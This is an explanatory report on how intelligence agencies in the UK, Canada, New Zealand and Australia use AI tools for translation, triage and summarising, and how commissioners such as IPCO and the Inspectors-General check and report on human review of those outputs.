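# Human Oversight of AI in National Security: How Independent Commissioners Review and Report on It

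## AI-assisted decisions in intelligence work and the people who check them

Human oversight of AI in national security means that people check what AI systems produce for intelligence and defence agencies, and that outsiders scrutinise those checks. Agencies use AI to translate, transcribe, sort and summarise more material than their staff could read, and when they discuss this publicly, they tend to say that a person checks the results. Because the work is secret, the public has almost no way to test that assurance and relies on a few outsiders who can see the files. These are judges who approve warrants, and commissioners and inspectors-general who examine what the agencies did and publish annual reports of their findings, often with classified parts left out.

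An oversight body is an institution outside an intelligence agency with legal power to examine the agency's conduct. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes by relying partly on an AI system's output. This definition is deliberately wide. An analyst who never opens a message because software ranked it low has relied on AI just as much as one who opens an investigation because software ranked a message high.

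### What agencies say they use AI for

*How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (CFJC Today, 2026), a Canadian Press round-up from January 2026, lists AI tools in use or planned at several agencies. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic spy agency, was about to pilot tools that transcribe audio, translate material and examine documents for its analysts, and planned to test a chatbot-style tool that helps staff write, edit and summarise. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, uses machine learning to find patterns in very large datasets and to classify malicious software. The federal police use face matching to sort images and video from their investigations. Foreign ministry officials have a tool, Document Cracker, that searches large document collections and scans new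 documents for particular people, places and topics.

Other countries' agencies describe similar work in less detail. The US National Security Agency wants AI to help analysts sift large data sets, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks of days or weeks to go "much faster", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. New Zealand's two agencies use AI to speed up slow jobs such as triage, the first rough sorting of large or messy data before a person analyses it, according to the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*. For the United Kingdom, the campaign group Privacy International could only list likely uses in its November 2026 report, *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, including summarising, translation and profiling. The group complains in a companion article,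 *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, that the agencies do nearly all of this in secret. The same caution applies to the Canadian list, which contains what the agencies chose to disclose.

CSIS spokesman Eric Balsam told the Canadian Press that AI outputs are "always subject to human review". How much a reviewer can catch depends on the task. Someone checking a summary can compare it with the original document if there is time. Someone checking a translation needs to know the language, and the agency may not have such a person available if it bought the tool because it was short of linguists. Triage is the hardest to check because the reviewer sees only what the software selected.

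Horsley was reassured to find that neither New Zealand agency relied on AI outputs for decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the triage unless "decision" means something fairly formal, like opening an investigation or seeking a warrant. Under the wider definition above, choosing what an analyst will read is also an AI-assisted decision, and probably the most common one at these agencies.

### "Human in the loop" and human review

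People in this field often say that a system has a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part at some point before the system's output takes effect. The phrase doesn't specify what the person can see, how long they have, or whether they can realistically say no. Oversight bodies also use the phrase. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees covert surveillance powers in the UK, was exploring AI tools for its own work in late 2024. In its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), it promised to "keep a human in the loop" and not to outsource its decisions.

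Human review, as used here, means that a person checks an AI output before anyone uses it or acts on it. This is narrower than having a human in the loop. A minister who signs a warrant is a human in the loop of a long process that may have begun with an AI output, but the signature counts as human review only if the minister looks at that output and asks whether it is right.

### One lead, from flag to annual report

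An invented case shows where the people sit. The procedure is the UK's; the agency's data, the message and the numbers are made up.

A British intelligence agency holds 12,000 voice messages collected under an earlier warrant. Software transcribes them, translates them, ranks them by likely interest and sends the top 60 to an analyst. One, from a phone number the agency does not recognise, is translated as "The device will be there on Friday." The speaker's word for "device" can also mean a household appliance.

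The analyst is the first person to review the message, and the only one whose job is to check the AI output. She sees the English line, its rank and perhaps a button that plays the recording. She can discard the message, correct the translation, send it to a linguist or write it up. She may well catch the ambiguity if she plays the recording and knows the language, but she may miss it if the text looks fluent and she has 59 other messages to get through. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. The analyst also cannot correct the ranking of an important message that the software placed 4,000th, because she never sees it.

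Suppose she writes a report that summarises the message in a sentence, alongside other grounds for suspicion. A colleague then uses the report to draft an application for a warrant to intercept the unknown number. He and his managers can decide that the case is too weak and drop the application.

The agency applies to a Secretary of State, a senior government minister, who sees its written case and can refuse the application. If the minister decides to issue the warrant, a Judicial Commissioner, one of the judges who work with IPCO, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. IPCO's *Authorisations* calls this two-stage approval the double lock. It applies to the most intrusive powers, though for some of them a senior officer takes the minister's place.

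Under section 23 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, in *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*, the judge reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim, rather than assessing the evidence afresh. The judge can ask for more information. If the judge refuses the warrant, giving written reasons, the minister may ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. Section 23 does not mention AI. The judge could ask who had checked a key machine-translated sentence, but only if someone had stated in the application that it was machine-translated.

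In an emergency, such as an immediate threat to life, the agency can act on the minister's decision alone, and the judge reviews that decision afterwards. If the judge refuses approval, the agency must stop the activity, and the judge may direct it to destroy what it collected.

Months later an IPCO inspector visits. Inspectors choose the files themselves, and IPCO's *Selecting material for inspection* describes a random sample plus cases that match certain priorities, such as past errors or sensitive material. If this file is chosen, the inspector reads the application, the approval and any renewal or cancellation, and can interview staff. According to IPCO's *Carrying out an inspection*, inspectors "may also review samples of material" from the operation, so an inspector could in principle examine the recording. The interception has already happened by then, but the inspector can criticise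 it, open an error investigation and press the agency to change its practice.

Finally, the Commissioner sends an annual report to the Prime Minister, who decides, in consultation with the Commissioner's office, whether publishing it in full would harm national security or other public interests. The report cannot stop anything in the case itself, and the warrant appears in it only as part of the year's total for interception warrants. Publication is also slow. The Commissioner submitted the report for 2024 in July 2025, and the government published it that December.

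If the word was mistranslated, the error gets harder to spot as the file moves along. The analyst could open the recording with one click. Her colleague had her report, the minister and the judge had an application based on that report, and the inspector has the file they all left. After the analyst, several careful people can handle a case like this without any of them having a particular reason to listen to the recording.

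### Three checks that people run together

The chain contains three kinds of check, and public discussion tends to merge them into a single reassurance that humans are in control.

Analysts check whether an AI output is right. The people who approve warrants decide whether an intrusion is justified, largely accepting the facts as the application presents them. Outside examiners check whether the agency followed the law and its own rules. They can also examine how well the analysts' reviews and the approval process work, though nothing guarantees that they will.

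A decision that passes one check may still fail another. An analyst can translate a message perfectly, and the agency can still request far more surveillance than the message justifies. A judge can properly approve a warrant based on a sentence the speaker never said. An agency therefore doesn't answer a question about AI mistakes by pointing out that judges approve its warrants. Horsley makes this point about New Zealand law, under which a warrant "would authorise the intrusion, not the use of AI as such".

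Much of the AI use in intelligence work is never reviewed by a judge, because an agency doesn't need a new warrant to have AI summarise a report, draft a memo or search documents it lawfully holds. The analyst's review is the only check on that work at the time, and only an outside examiner can later find out whether the review was done well.

### Who the outside bodies are

In the United Kingdom, IPCO's Judicial Commissioners give the second approval that warrants need under the double lock, and its inspectors examine how authorities use their powers. Sir Brian Leveson was Commissioner for the 2024 report. The scope of interest in AI that IPCO (2025) set out begins with whether AI increases the number of people authorities can investigate and how it changes the intrusion on their privacy. These are good questions, but they don't cover how well analysts catch errors.

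In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, does part of this work by approving or refusing certain ministerial authorisations for CSE and CSIS before they take effect. The commissioner sees everything the minister saw except Cabinet confidences. Commissioner Simon Noël reports 14 decisions for the year in the *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, 2026), of which 13 were full approvals and one was a partial approval. These authorisations cover broad activities, such as CSE's collection of foreign intelligence, so a single flagged message would not normally reach him.

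The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews Canadian agencies' conduct after the fact. In an October 2025 letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, it told ministers that it was opening a study of AI. The study will cover how the security agencies define, use and oversee the technology. NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, expects it to highlight "potential gaps or risks", according to the Canadian broadcaster CJME.

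Australia and New Zealand each have an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The Australian office examines whether the country's intelligence agencies act legally and properly. IGIS (2026) stated that it did not yet use AI in its oversight work but had begun exploring the possibilities. The New Zealand office covers that country's security service and its signals intelligence bureau. It reviews warrants routinely and investigates complaints. Under the standard in *Work Programme 2026-27* (Horsley, 2026), the agencies must act lawfully and as "New Zealanders would think proper". The United States has no single counterpart; inspectors-general attached to the agencies share the job with Congress and others.

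### The scale of the work

IPCO reports that in 2024 it oversaw about 600 public authorities, most of them police forces, councils, prisons and regulators with no intelligence role. It authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections, only 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence.

The 300,000 figure can mislead because very few of those cases went through the double lock. Including approvals that did not pass through IPCO, UK authorities obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations that year. Of these, 345,567 (95%) were for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. IPCO's own staff decide most of those requests, with no minister or judge involved. The categories in which IPCO reports that a Judicial Commissioner could approve or refuse add up to roughly 7,200 cases, about 2% of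 the total.

The judges refused 13 of them, or about 0.2%. For targeted interception, the power in the invented case, they considered 3,059 warrants and refused one. The low refusal rate could mean that agencies prepare careful applications or that judges rarely find a reason to object, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. It also leaves out milder resistance, such as the 93 cases in which judges asked questions. Some of those applicants revised their requests before winning approval. IPCO's communications data staff rejected only 65 applications outright in some 320,000 decisions, but they sent 29,129 (about 9%) back for more work.

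Judges also have limited time. In October 2024 IPCO went from 15 Judicial Commissioners each working 90 days a year to 13 working 80, which cut the total from 1,350 judge-days to 1,040. IPCO expected no loss of service in authorisations. At the new level, the 2024 caseload averages about seven cases per judge-day, before subtracting the days judges spend on inspections. This average is crude because some cases must be far quicker than others, but it leaves little time for a judge to trace a sentence in an application back to a recording.

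## What the law requires and how commissioners inspect

UK law has its strictest requirements for human decisions when an agency wants a warrant that needs the double lock. It requires much less when an agency uses software to draw conclusions about people from data it already holds. The main rule in that case is section 96 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which an agency can satisfy easily.

### Where the law demands a human decision

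Section 96, in the part of the Act that governs the intelligence services, bars an agency from making a decision that significantly affects a person if the decision is based solely on automated processing of that person's data. A decision with legal effects for the person always counts as significant. The ban does not apply if the law requires or authorises the decision, if the person has consented, or if the decision is a step towards a contract with them. Agencies rarely ask for consent, so the exception for legal authority matters most. When a decision falls under that exception, section 97, in *Intelligence services processing* (2018), gives the person a right to intervene, but this is of little use to someone who does not know that the agency is interested in them.

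Since 5 February 2026 the Act has also defined "entirely automated". A decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it, even if nobody uses that opportunity. If an analyst approves 500 flags in a row without opening any of them, none of those decisions is entirely automated in law, because the analyst had the opportunity to reject each one.

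The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which introduced this definition, set a higher standard for nearly everyone else. For companies, ordinary public bodies and the police, a decision counts as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. Under a national security exemption, a police force can decline to tell someone about an automated decision, or to let them contest it, but it must then reconsider the decision itself as soon as it reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. Parliament therefore requires more human involvement from a police force that invokes national security than from MI5, the domestic security service, in its routine work.

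The weaker test is easier to apply, because an inspector can see from a workflow whether an opportunity existed, whereas people can argue for a long time about what is meaningful. But a system passes it even if nobody ever uses that opportunity.

An agency can set aside even this modest rule. Section 110, also in *Intelligence services processing*, removes most data protection principles and all the individual's rights, including those in sections 96 and 97, where safeguarding national security requires it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells agencies that their processing must still be lawful. The UK government's *Factsheet 4 intelligence services processing* (2018) gives the example of not tipping off a terrorist suspect, and describes the exemption as applying only as far as national security requires. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that an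 agency required the exemption. The UK government's *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State* (2024) is one such certificate for MI5.

By the government's own account, agencies should rarely need to apply the exemption to the ban on automated decisions. It is easy to see why they might need an exemption from telling a suspect about such a decision, since that would reveal the investigation. It is harder to see why national security would require a decision in which no analyst could intervene, except perhaps when software has to block a cyberattack within seconds. Outsiders can't check whether agencies use the exemption that sparingly.

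None of this would help much in the hypothetical case of the mistranslated voice message. The analyst could reject the translation, so the process included an opportunity for a human to intervene. No human took part in ranking another message 4,000th, but it would be hard to argue that leaving a message unread is a decision that significantly affects the speaker.

New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 does not expressly address AI, so Horsley, the country's Inspector-General, starts from what an agency does with the technology. Testing a tool on dummy data is lawful anyway and needs no authorisation, but using AI to help with covert surveillance in a private place needs a warrant, because the surveillance would otherwise be unlawful. Horsley therefore treats a warrant as authorising the intrusion and not the AI. One awkward consequence is that an agency could replace a careful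 human transcriber with a poor speech model halfway through an operation, and the warrant would be just as valid.

New Zealand's 2025 guidance for public bodies fills part of the gap in the law by calling for human oversight, impact assessments, and audit and evaluation of AI. The intelligence agencies can follow it, but their need for secrecy limits how much they can explain their systems to the public. They have not signed the country's Algorithm Charter, whose signatories promise to consult the people affected and give them a way to challenge decisions. Horsley accepts that the charter suits agencies that work in the open, and found the intelligence agencies' policies reasonably consistent with it.

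The main international rules on AI make similar exceptions. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, and overseers must be able to override the output and stay alert to automation bias. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it would otherwise be a natural model for intelligence agencies. The exclusion depends on the use, so the same translation product can fall under the Act in a hospital and outside it in a spy agency. None of the five countries covered here belongs to the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK signed in 2024, lets a country leave out activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The United States has directives written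 specifically for AI in national security work.

### What IPCO counts as AI

Because there is so little in statute about AI, a lot depends on what the commissioners choose to examine. IPCO defined its remit in the Scope of Interest in AI, which it developed in 2024 and published in March 2025. The document combines a test of the technology with a test of its use.

IPCO looks for systems that operate autonomously, adapt to new information, or generate new outputs such as text, images or predictions. These include purpose-built tools, off-the-shelf products and AI features inside common software. The system must also relate to investigatory powers, such as the legal powers to intercept messages, hack devices and run informants. It might help staff prepare an application to use a power, carry out the authorised activity, analyse the data they obtain, or manage how they keep, share and delete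 that data.

The software that transcribed, translated and ranked the voice messages in the invented case would clearly qualify. So would a chatbot that helped the analyst's colleague draft the warrant application. The same chatbot probably wouldn't qualify when summarising newspaper articles for a briefing, because nobody used an investigatory power to get the articles. A fixed keyword search would probably fail the technology test, though it can cause an analyst to miss an important message just as a model can.

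This definition is sensibly broad, and the part about embedded features may be the hardest to apply because an agency can acquire such a feature through a software update without anyone deciding to buy AI. IPCO expects AI to have an early and significant impact on intelligence work, according to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*, so the number of systems in scope will presumably grow quickly.

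IPCO's notice of publication described the Scope as the basis for "information gathering discussions" during inspections. The Scope sets out what inspectors should ask about but contains no standard of human review that an agency could fail to meet.

### The proportionality aid

A month later IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of six outside experts, published a more detailed document, the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). Proportionality here means whether the benefit of using a particular AI model justifies the intrusion and other drawbacks. The panel based the aid on a 2023 framework from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. The aid lists 26 questions arranged by the four stages of a model's life, plus nine for an overall evaluation. The panel states that the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and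 that the questions have no right or wrong answers. IPCO (2025) pointed out when it launched the aid that the panel's advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner.

At the concept stage, before anyone builds the tool, the panel asks whether the capability is new or a small improvement on an old one, and why simpler rules would not work. It asks what happens when the model flags something wrongly or misses something it should have flagged, and whether the tool is still appropriate when the situation is urgent or the potential harm is high. It also asks about unavoidable biases and who decides how often to retrain and retest the model.

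The development stage has eleven questions, mostly about data. These cover where the data came from, how sensitive it is, whether the developers could manage with less, and what assurances any outside supplier has given. Developers also have to justify the statistical measures they use in testing. One question covers how much human inspection takes place, why it is necessary, and whether there should be more or less of it.

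In the operation stage, the panel asks whether the live data resembles the data used in testing, and whether staff can understand the results, act on them and halt the system partway. It also asks how much of the data or results people need to inspect, and whether they can do so given the volume and speed of the output. This is the most useful question in the aid for judging a claim of human review. Suppose an analyst in the invented case needs four minutes to play each voice message and compare it with the translation. Reviewing the top 60 would take four hours, while reviewing all 12,000 would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. An agency that reviewed only the top 60 would have to tell the panel that its staff had checked 0.5% of the messages the software processed.

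The exploitation stage covers what happens to the results. The panel asks who receives them, whether those people understand the AI's limitations, and how staff report harmful outcomes. It also asks about "model chains", in which one model's output becomes another model's input or training data without human intervention.

In the overall evaluation, the panel asks whether a human exercises judgement before a result triggers more data collection or another AI tool. It also asks whether human inspection of data is "minimal and feasible". Keeping inspection minimal protects privacy, because an analyst who listens to a stranger's phone call has arguably intruded more than software that processed the call and discarded it. Human review protects people from errors but also exposes more of their lives to an official, and users of the aid must decide how to balance the two.

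The panel's questions about the adequacy of testing are mainly about testing models. It doesn't ask how many errors the human reviewers catch, so an agency could answer all 35 questions carefully without ever having measured the reviewers' performance.

### An inspection, step by step

Inspectors read policy logs and training modules as well as case files, according to IPCO. Judicial Commissioners sometimes join inspections, which lets them challenge an authority's methods directly. Inspecting an AI system can be divided into six steps, each of which needs different records.

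| Step | What the inspector needs from the agency |
|---|---|
| Find out which systems exist | A list of AI tools and embedded AI features, with each one's purpose, supplier, version, data and responsible manager |
| Send written questions | Policies, risk and privacy assessments, legal advice, and any earlier answers on the same subject |
| Interview staff | Training records, workload figures and the instructions that reviewers follow |
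| Sample case files | The original AI output, the reviewer's name and decision, and any corrections, all linked to the file |
| Examine the system | Test results, logs, settings, the supplier's contract and the source material |
| Make recommendations and follow up | A dated list of actions, a person responsible for each, and evidence that the change works |

Inspectors can't sample the output of an AI system they haven't been told about. In New Zealand, one task of the agencies' expert advisory group when Horsley published his summary in June 2026 was to create a central repository of AI systems. The British agencies have had trouble keeping track even of physical devices. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to review their removable media, such as USB sticks, tablets and laptops. Both were unable to find a considerable number of devices that might have held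 classified material, some of it potentially top secret, though most of the missing devices had encryption or a PIN. IPCO blamed poor auditing of how the agencies issued and recovered devices. A list of AI features is likely to be harder to maintain, because a software update can add one without anyone having to sign for it.

Inspectors who send written questions rely on the agency knowing the answers. Horsley found guidance on AI spread across the New Zealand agencies' document systems and warned that vital information could become scattered as the number of tools grows. He wants one authoritative, current source for each tool. Without one, an official could unknowingly give an inspector outdated rules.

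Inspections also depend on the candour of the bodies being inspected. Inspectors in Northern Ireland asked the police specifically about operations involving confidential journalistic or legally privileged material. But the police did not mention a 2023 operation to monitor a journalist's posts on X, according to Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists*.

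The more serious example concerns Agent X, an MI5 informant. MI5 normally neither confirms nor denies that someone is its agent, but an officer had departed from this policy when speaking to a BBC journalist. MI5 falsely told the courts that it had kept to the policy, and repeated this to IPCO. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings of the Deputy Commissioner, Sir John Goldring, who investigated the case. The file contained evidence that should have prompted someone to look further. By the second time MI5 reassured IPCO, it "should certainly" have made more checks. The case did not involve AI, but "a person always checks the output" is a similar assurance. The official who gives it is often repeating what colleagues said, so an inspector learns little from it without also looking at the records.

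IPCO has the power to make agencies supply better information. In a dispute over requests for data held by American companies, it used the Investigatory Powers Act to require MI5 and other authorities to state what period of stored data they wanted. MI5 had argued that inspectors could look at this afterwards, but IPCO wanted the judges to see it when the targeting began. MI5 started making the change towards the end of 2024. IPCO could presumably use the same power to require warrant applications to state when a key sentence is a machine translation.

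In interviews, an inspector can ask an analyst whether she plays the recordings and what she does when there are too many. Inspectors need technical expertise to judge whether a confident answer to a technical question is a good one, and few people at IPCO have it. The Technology Advisory Panel's six members each have contracts for 20 days a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, and divide their time roughly equally between advising judges, attending inspections and following new technology. That comes to about 40 expert-days a year for inspections. If all those days went to the 36 inspections of intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024, each inspection would get about one day.

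Dame Muffy Calder, the computer scientist who chairs the panel, told Computer Weekly that she works more than her allotted days and that members know whom to ask when a subject is outside their expertise. On inspections, members help inspectors phrase a question or understand the reply. The panel has taken part in AI workshops at GCHQ and developed a training programme for judges and IPCO staff. These are sensible ways to get more from a small group, but they don't give a panel with 40 days the capacity to test systems. Half of the members come from the defence industry or the intelligence services. They know how the agencies work, though critics may reasonably wonder whether they are too close to the agencies.

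Sampling case files works badly if the files don't show where staff used AI. Suppose an AI output contributed to one file in 20 and an inspector draws 20 files at random. There is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them involved AI. An inspector who can search for AI use can choose 20 relevant files. IPCO is building a feature into its warrant system that lets judges flag a case for inspection, which would help if the judge knew that AI was involved. A smaller budget has delayed the wider upgrade to the system.

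Other basic records may be missing. When IPCO and the ICO jointly assessed police handling of covert material in 2024, they found weak internal auditing, poor training and missing data protection impact assessments. These were police forces rather than intelligence agencies, but an AI inspection would rely on the same types of document.

To examine a system itself, inspectors have to go beyond the paperwork. One precedent is from 2019, when the Technology Advisory Panel was closely involved in inspections of MI5 after serious compliance failures in the "technical environment" where it processed data obtained under warrants. Suppliers' secrecy can make commercial AI harder to inspect. An agency that buys a translation model may not know what data it was trained on, and the supplier may regard this as a trade secret. How much an inspector learns about the model may therefore depend on the contract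 the agency negotiated. A linguist can still check the translations, provided the agency has kept the recordings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes a related complaint about AI in general, that large technology companies can pass liability to organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often poorly placed to identify the risks.

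Ministers can also withhold documents. During an inspection in November 2023, IPCO learned of assessments that the Foreign Office had cited in applications for certain authorisations under the Intelligence Services Act. IPCO asked to see them, and officials referred the request to the Foreign Secretary, who refused, saying the documents fell outside IPCO's remit. The Foreign Office instead offered a summary of the minister's conclusions. No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. IPCO's summary puts the refusal in 2023, but its detailed account dates it to 3 July 2024. A new Foreign Secretary took office that month, and the Commissioner sent him a legal analysis and a formal request under his powers to compel disclosure. IPCO received the documents in September, ten months after the inspection.

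IPCO won, and in its view the episode established that it decides which documents are relevant. But an agency could easily make the same offer about an AI tool and provide a summary of the test results instead of the full results. If the full results then took ten months to arrive, the agency might well have moved on to a different model by then.

Finally, the inspectors make recommendations and check whether the agency has acted on them. After the devices went missing, the agencies changed their procedures and introduced tracking, and IPCO is keeping the matter under review. IPCO has also repeatedly raised the problem of the outdated computer systems that authorities use to manage intercepted material, but complains that there is still no coherent plan to replace them.

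A finding can also lead to a change in the rule. The official code on communications data told authorities not to rely on data protection exemptions to invite telecoms companies to hand over such data voluntarily. MI5 and GCHQ read this narrowly. Leveson, the Commissioner, called part of their argument "wholly unrealistic" and concluded that they had made an error, though he accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable. The government dropped the paragraph from the new code in June 2025. This may have been the right outcome, but a reader told only that the issue was closed could easily assume that the agencies had changed their practice.

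### Money and jurisdiction

IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, roughly £0.6 million (4%) less than the year before. Applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024, and the office had taken on several new duties since 2017 without extra funding. IPCO expected to absorb the cut by reordering its work and becoming more efficient, but warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. When the 2024 report came out, Leveson added that overseeing AI demanded "greater technical expertise" (IPCO, *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

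Computer Weekly puts the combined 2024–25 budget of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 at £4.5 billion, nearly 300 times IPCO's budget. IPCO also spends part of its budget on work outside intelligence. Detailed AI inspections are especially exposed to cuts. An office short of money still has to decide the warrant applications that arrive each day, but it can put off a week of comparing translations with recordings, and few people outside would notice.

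Australia has worked on a different weakness, the Inspector-General's lack of full oversight of some agencies. Its parliament has passed the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025, which extends oversight by the Inspector-General and a parliamentary committee to all ten intelligence agencies. According to The Lawyer Mag's *Parliament passes national intelligence oversight bill*, these include the federal police, the Criminal Intelligence Commission, the Department of Home Affairs and AUSTRAC, which analyses financial transactions. The committee can also ask the Inspector-General to inquire into an agency's operations. The Law Council of Australia welcomed the bill but said it could have gone further.

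Wider jurisdiction should help with overseeing AI because one agency may act on the output of another's system. If software at AUSTRAC flagged a payment and the federal police opened an investigation in response, a single inspector could follow the lead from one agency to the other. But the change also gives the Inspector-General's office more systems to find and understand, which takes staff as well as legal access.

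### The argument over gaps in UK law

Privacy International argued in November 2026 that the Investigatory Powers Act has not kept up with AI and leaves "serious gaps". It pointed out that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, particularly in automated decision-making. In a companion article, it concludes that the UK agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". It suggests that the new tools may change surveillance as much as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s.

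Two months earlier, the parliamentary human rights committee had reached a similar view of AI law in general. It called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, though its main examples came from outside intelligence work.

Officials argue that Britain already supervises its agencies unusually closely. The UK government's *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework* describes independent oversight as "unprecedented". In December 2025 Starmer (2025), then Prime Minister, pointed Parliament to the Commissioner's independent oversight, including inspections and approvals by judges. Leveson reports that oversight bodies in Europe and elsewhere see the British system as a benchmark. These statements all predate Privacy International's report, so they don't answer its criticisms.

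The government and Privacy International are partly talking about different things. The government's case is strongest on how agencies obtain data, where the law requires warrants and independent approval. Privacy International is more concerned with what software does with the data afterwards, and there the text of the law supports the group. The law sets a weaker test of human involvement for the agencies than for the police, and the agencies can claim an exemption even from that.

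"Few guardrails or consequences" is too strong a description of the whole system, though. Agencies still need warrants for the most intrusive activities, IPCO treats AI as part of its remit, and its commissioner prevailed over a Foreign Secretary. Privacy International also had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries. It can show that the law would permit careless use of AI, but not how often this happens. IPCO could find out, and its inspectors now ask about AI when they visit.

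## What commissioners have reported about human review of AI

Commissioners in Australia and New Zealand have each published a review of how their country's intelligence agencies use AI, and both were broadly satisfied. They reported mostly on the agencies' rules and attitudes, and neither gave a figure for how often the agencies' human reviewers catch a wrong output. Rules and attitudes are a sensible place to start, but an agency can have good rules and conscientious staff and still miss most errors.

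### Four grades of evidence

Suppose the analyst in the invented case works under a rule that she must play the recording before she quotes a machine translation in a report. An inspector might have any of four kinds of evidence about that rule, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- A policy exists. The inspector has read the rule in a manual.
- Staff say they follow it. The analyst, or more often her manager, tells the inspector that she plays the recordings.
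- Files show it. According to the system's log, she opened the recording before she wrote the report.
- Tests measure it. Someone has given analysts a batch of translations with known mistakes and counted how many they corrected.

Good evidence of one kind doesn't guarantee good evidence of the next. An analyst may honestly describe how she works on a quiet day and do something else on a busy one. A log can show that she played a recording, but not that she knew the dialect or was still paying attention at the end of her shift.

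An agency's files are also only as reliable as its record-keeping. Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says*, citing IPCO's annual report for 2025, that GCHQ now puts its missing storage devices "in the thousands". A GCHQ spokesperson blamed flaws in the data from the agency's tracking system and said it had since acted on all IPCO's recommendations. If the data was flawed, an inspector who trusted the old register would have been misled without anyone lying.

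These grades measure how much evidence the public has, not how well an agency performs. An agency that has shown outsiders only a policy may still be reviewing its AI outputs very well.

### Written answers from six agencies

Australia's Inspector-General conducted the first of these reviews. His *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) examined how six agencies used AI and whether he needed to investigate further. The agencies were the domestic security service ASIO, the foreign intelligence service ASIS, the signals agency ASD, the imagery and mapping agency AGO, the defence intelligence body DIO and the Office of National Intelligence. He began the inquiry by writing to their heads on 24 January 2024. His office sent each agency written questions, followed up where needed, and finished on 19 April.

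Under Australian law, a preliminary inquiry helps the Inspector-General decide whether he may investigate something and whether he should. Jessup also wanted this one to provide assurance that the agencies were using AI legally, properly and in accordance with human rights, and to help him work out what AI would mean for his office.

Jessup concluded that he could inquire further but didn't need to. He had identified no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, and saw no immediate need to change how his office worked. The agencies were at different stages of adopting AI. They mainly used it to make sense of large, messy collections of data, and Jessup also listed translation as a benefit. None was using it to act or make decisions autonomously, though a few wanted to explore more autonomous systems.

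Jessup's main finding on human review was that AI was adding to human judgement, not replacing it. He cited the agencies' responses to his questions, which he thought showed how much importance they placed on human judgement. In the terms above, this means that staff say they follow the policy, and here "staff" means whoever answered on behalf of the agency heads. His published report doesn't mention interviews with analysts or sampling of their cases.

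He claimed somewhat stronger evidence on a related point, reporting that his office "found evidence of agencies actively assessing training datasets" for bias. He did not describe this evidence, which could well have come from files. But it concerns training data, and an agency could clean that data thoroughly while its analysts approved every output without reading it.

Jessup named automation bias as an additional challenge and warned that it could devalue people's critical evaluation. His account of how agencies were dealing with the risks is less convincing. He listed ethical frameworks and wrote that the human-centred approach of most agencies "ensures that human judgement remains at the forefront" in their decisions. This is close to circular, because automation bias is a weakness in human judgement that a commitment to human judgement does not cure. He also didn't explain why he wrote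 "most agencies" and not all six.

Some of the safeguards were still plans. Jessup said agencies were "implementing or planning" rigorous governance for approving AI systems, and were seeking to set up continuous review and compliance checks. Only some had ethics boards. Many organisations were at the same stage in early 2024, so it would be unfair to blame the agencies for this, but the report doesn't make clear which of the six had working safeguards.

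In three recommendations, Jessup asked the agencies to "continue" refining their governance and approval processes, making AI systems more transparent and auditable, and talking to policymakers about new rules on AI. The recommendation on auditability comes closest to addressing human review, since an auditable system would presumably record what reviewers did with each output. Jessup did not ask any agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

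The recommendation about policymakers is unusual for an overseer, because it is partly meant to ensure that new laws "don't preclude" the agencies' activities. Jessup reasoned that AI principles are usually written for public-facing services and don't always suit covert work. He has a point, since it would be absurd to require agencies to tell a suspect under surveillance that software has assessed them. But a duty to test reviewers would work just as well in secret as in public.

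Jessup reported "no concerns", but he also wrote that his office did not propose to "make any legality or propriety findings", so he had not found that the agencies' use of AI was lawful. He had asked, heard nothing that worried him, and stopped. That is a normal way to decide whether to open a full inquiry. It is a weaker basis for the assurance he also set out to provide, because an agency that had never measured its reviewers' mistakes would have had none to disclose.

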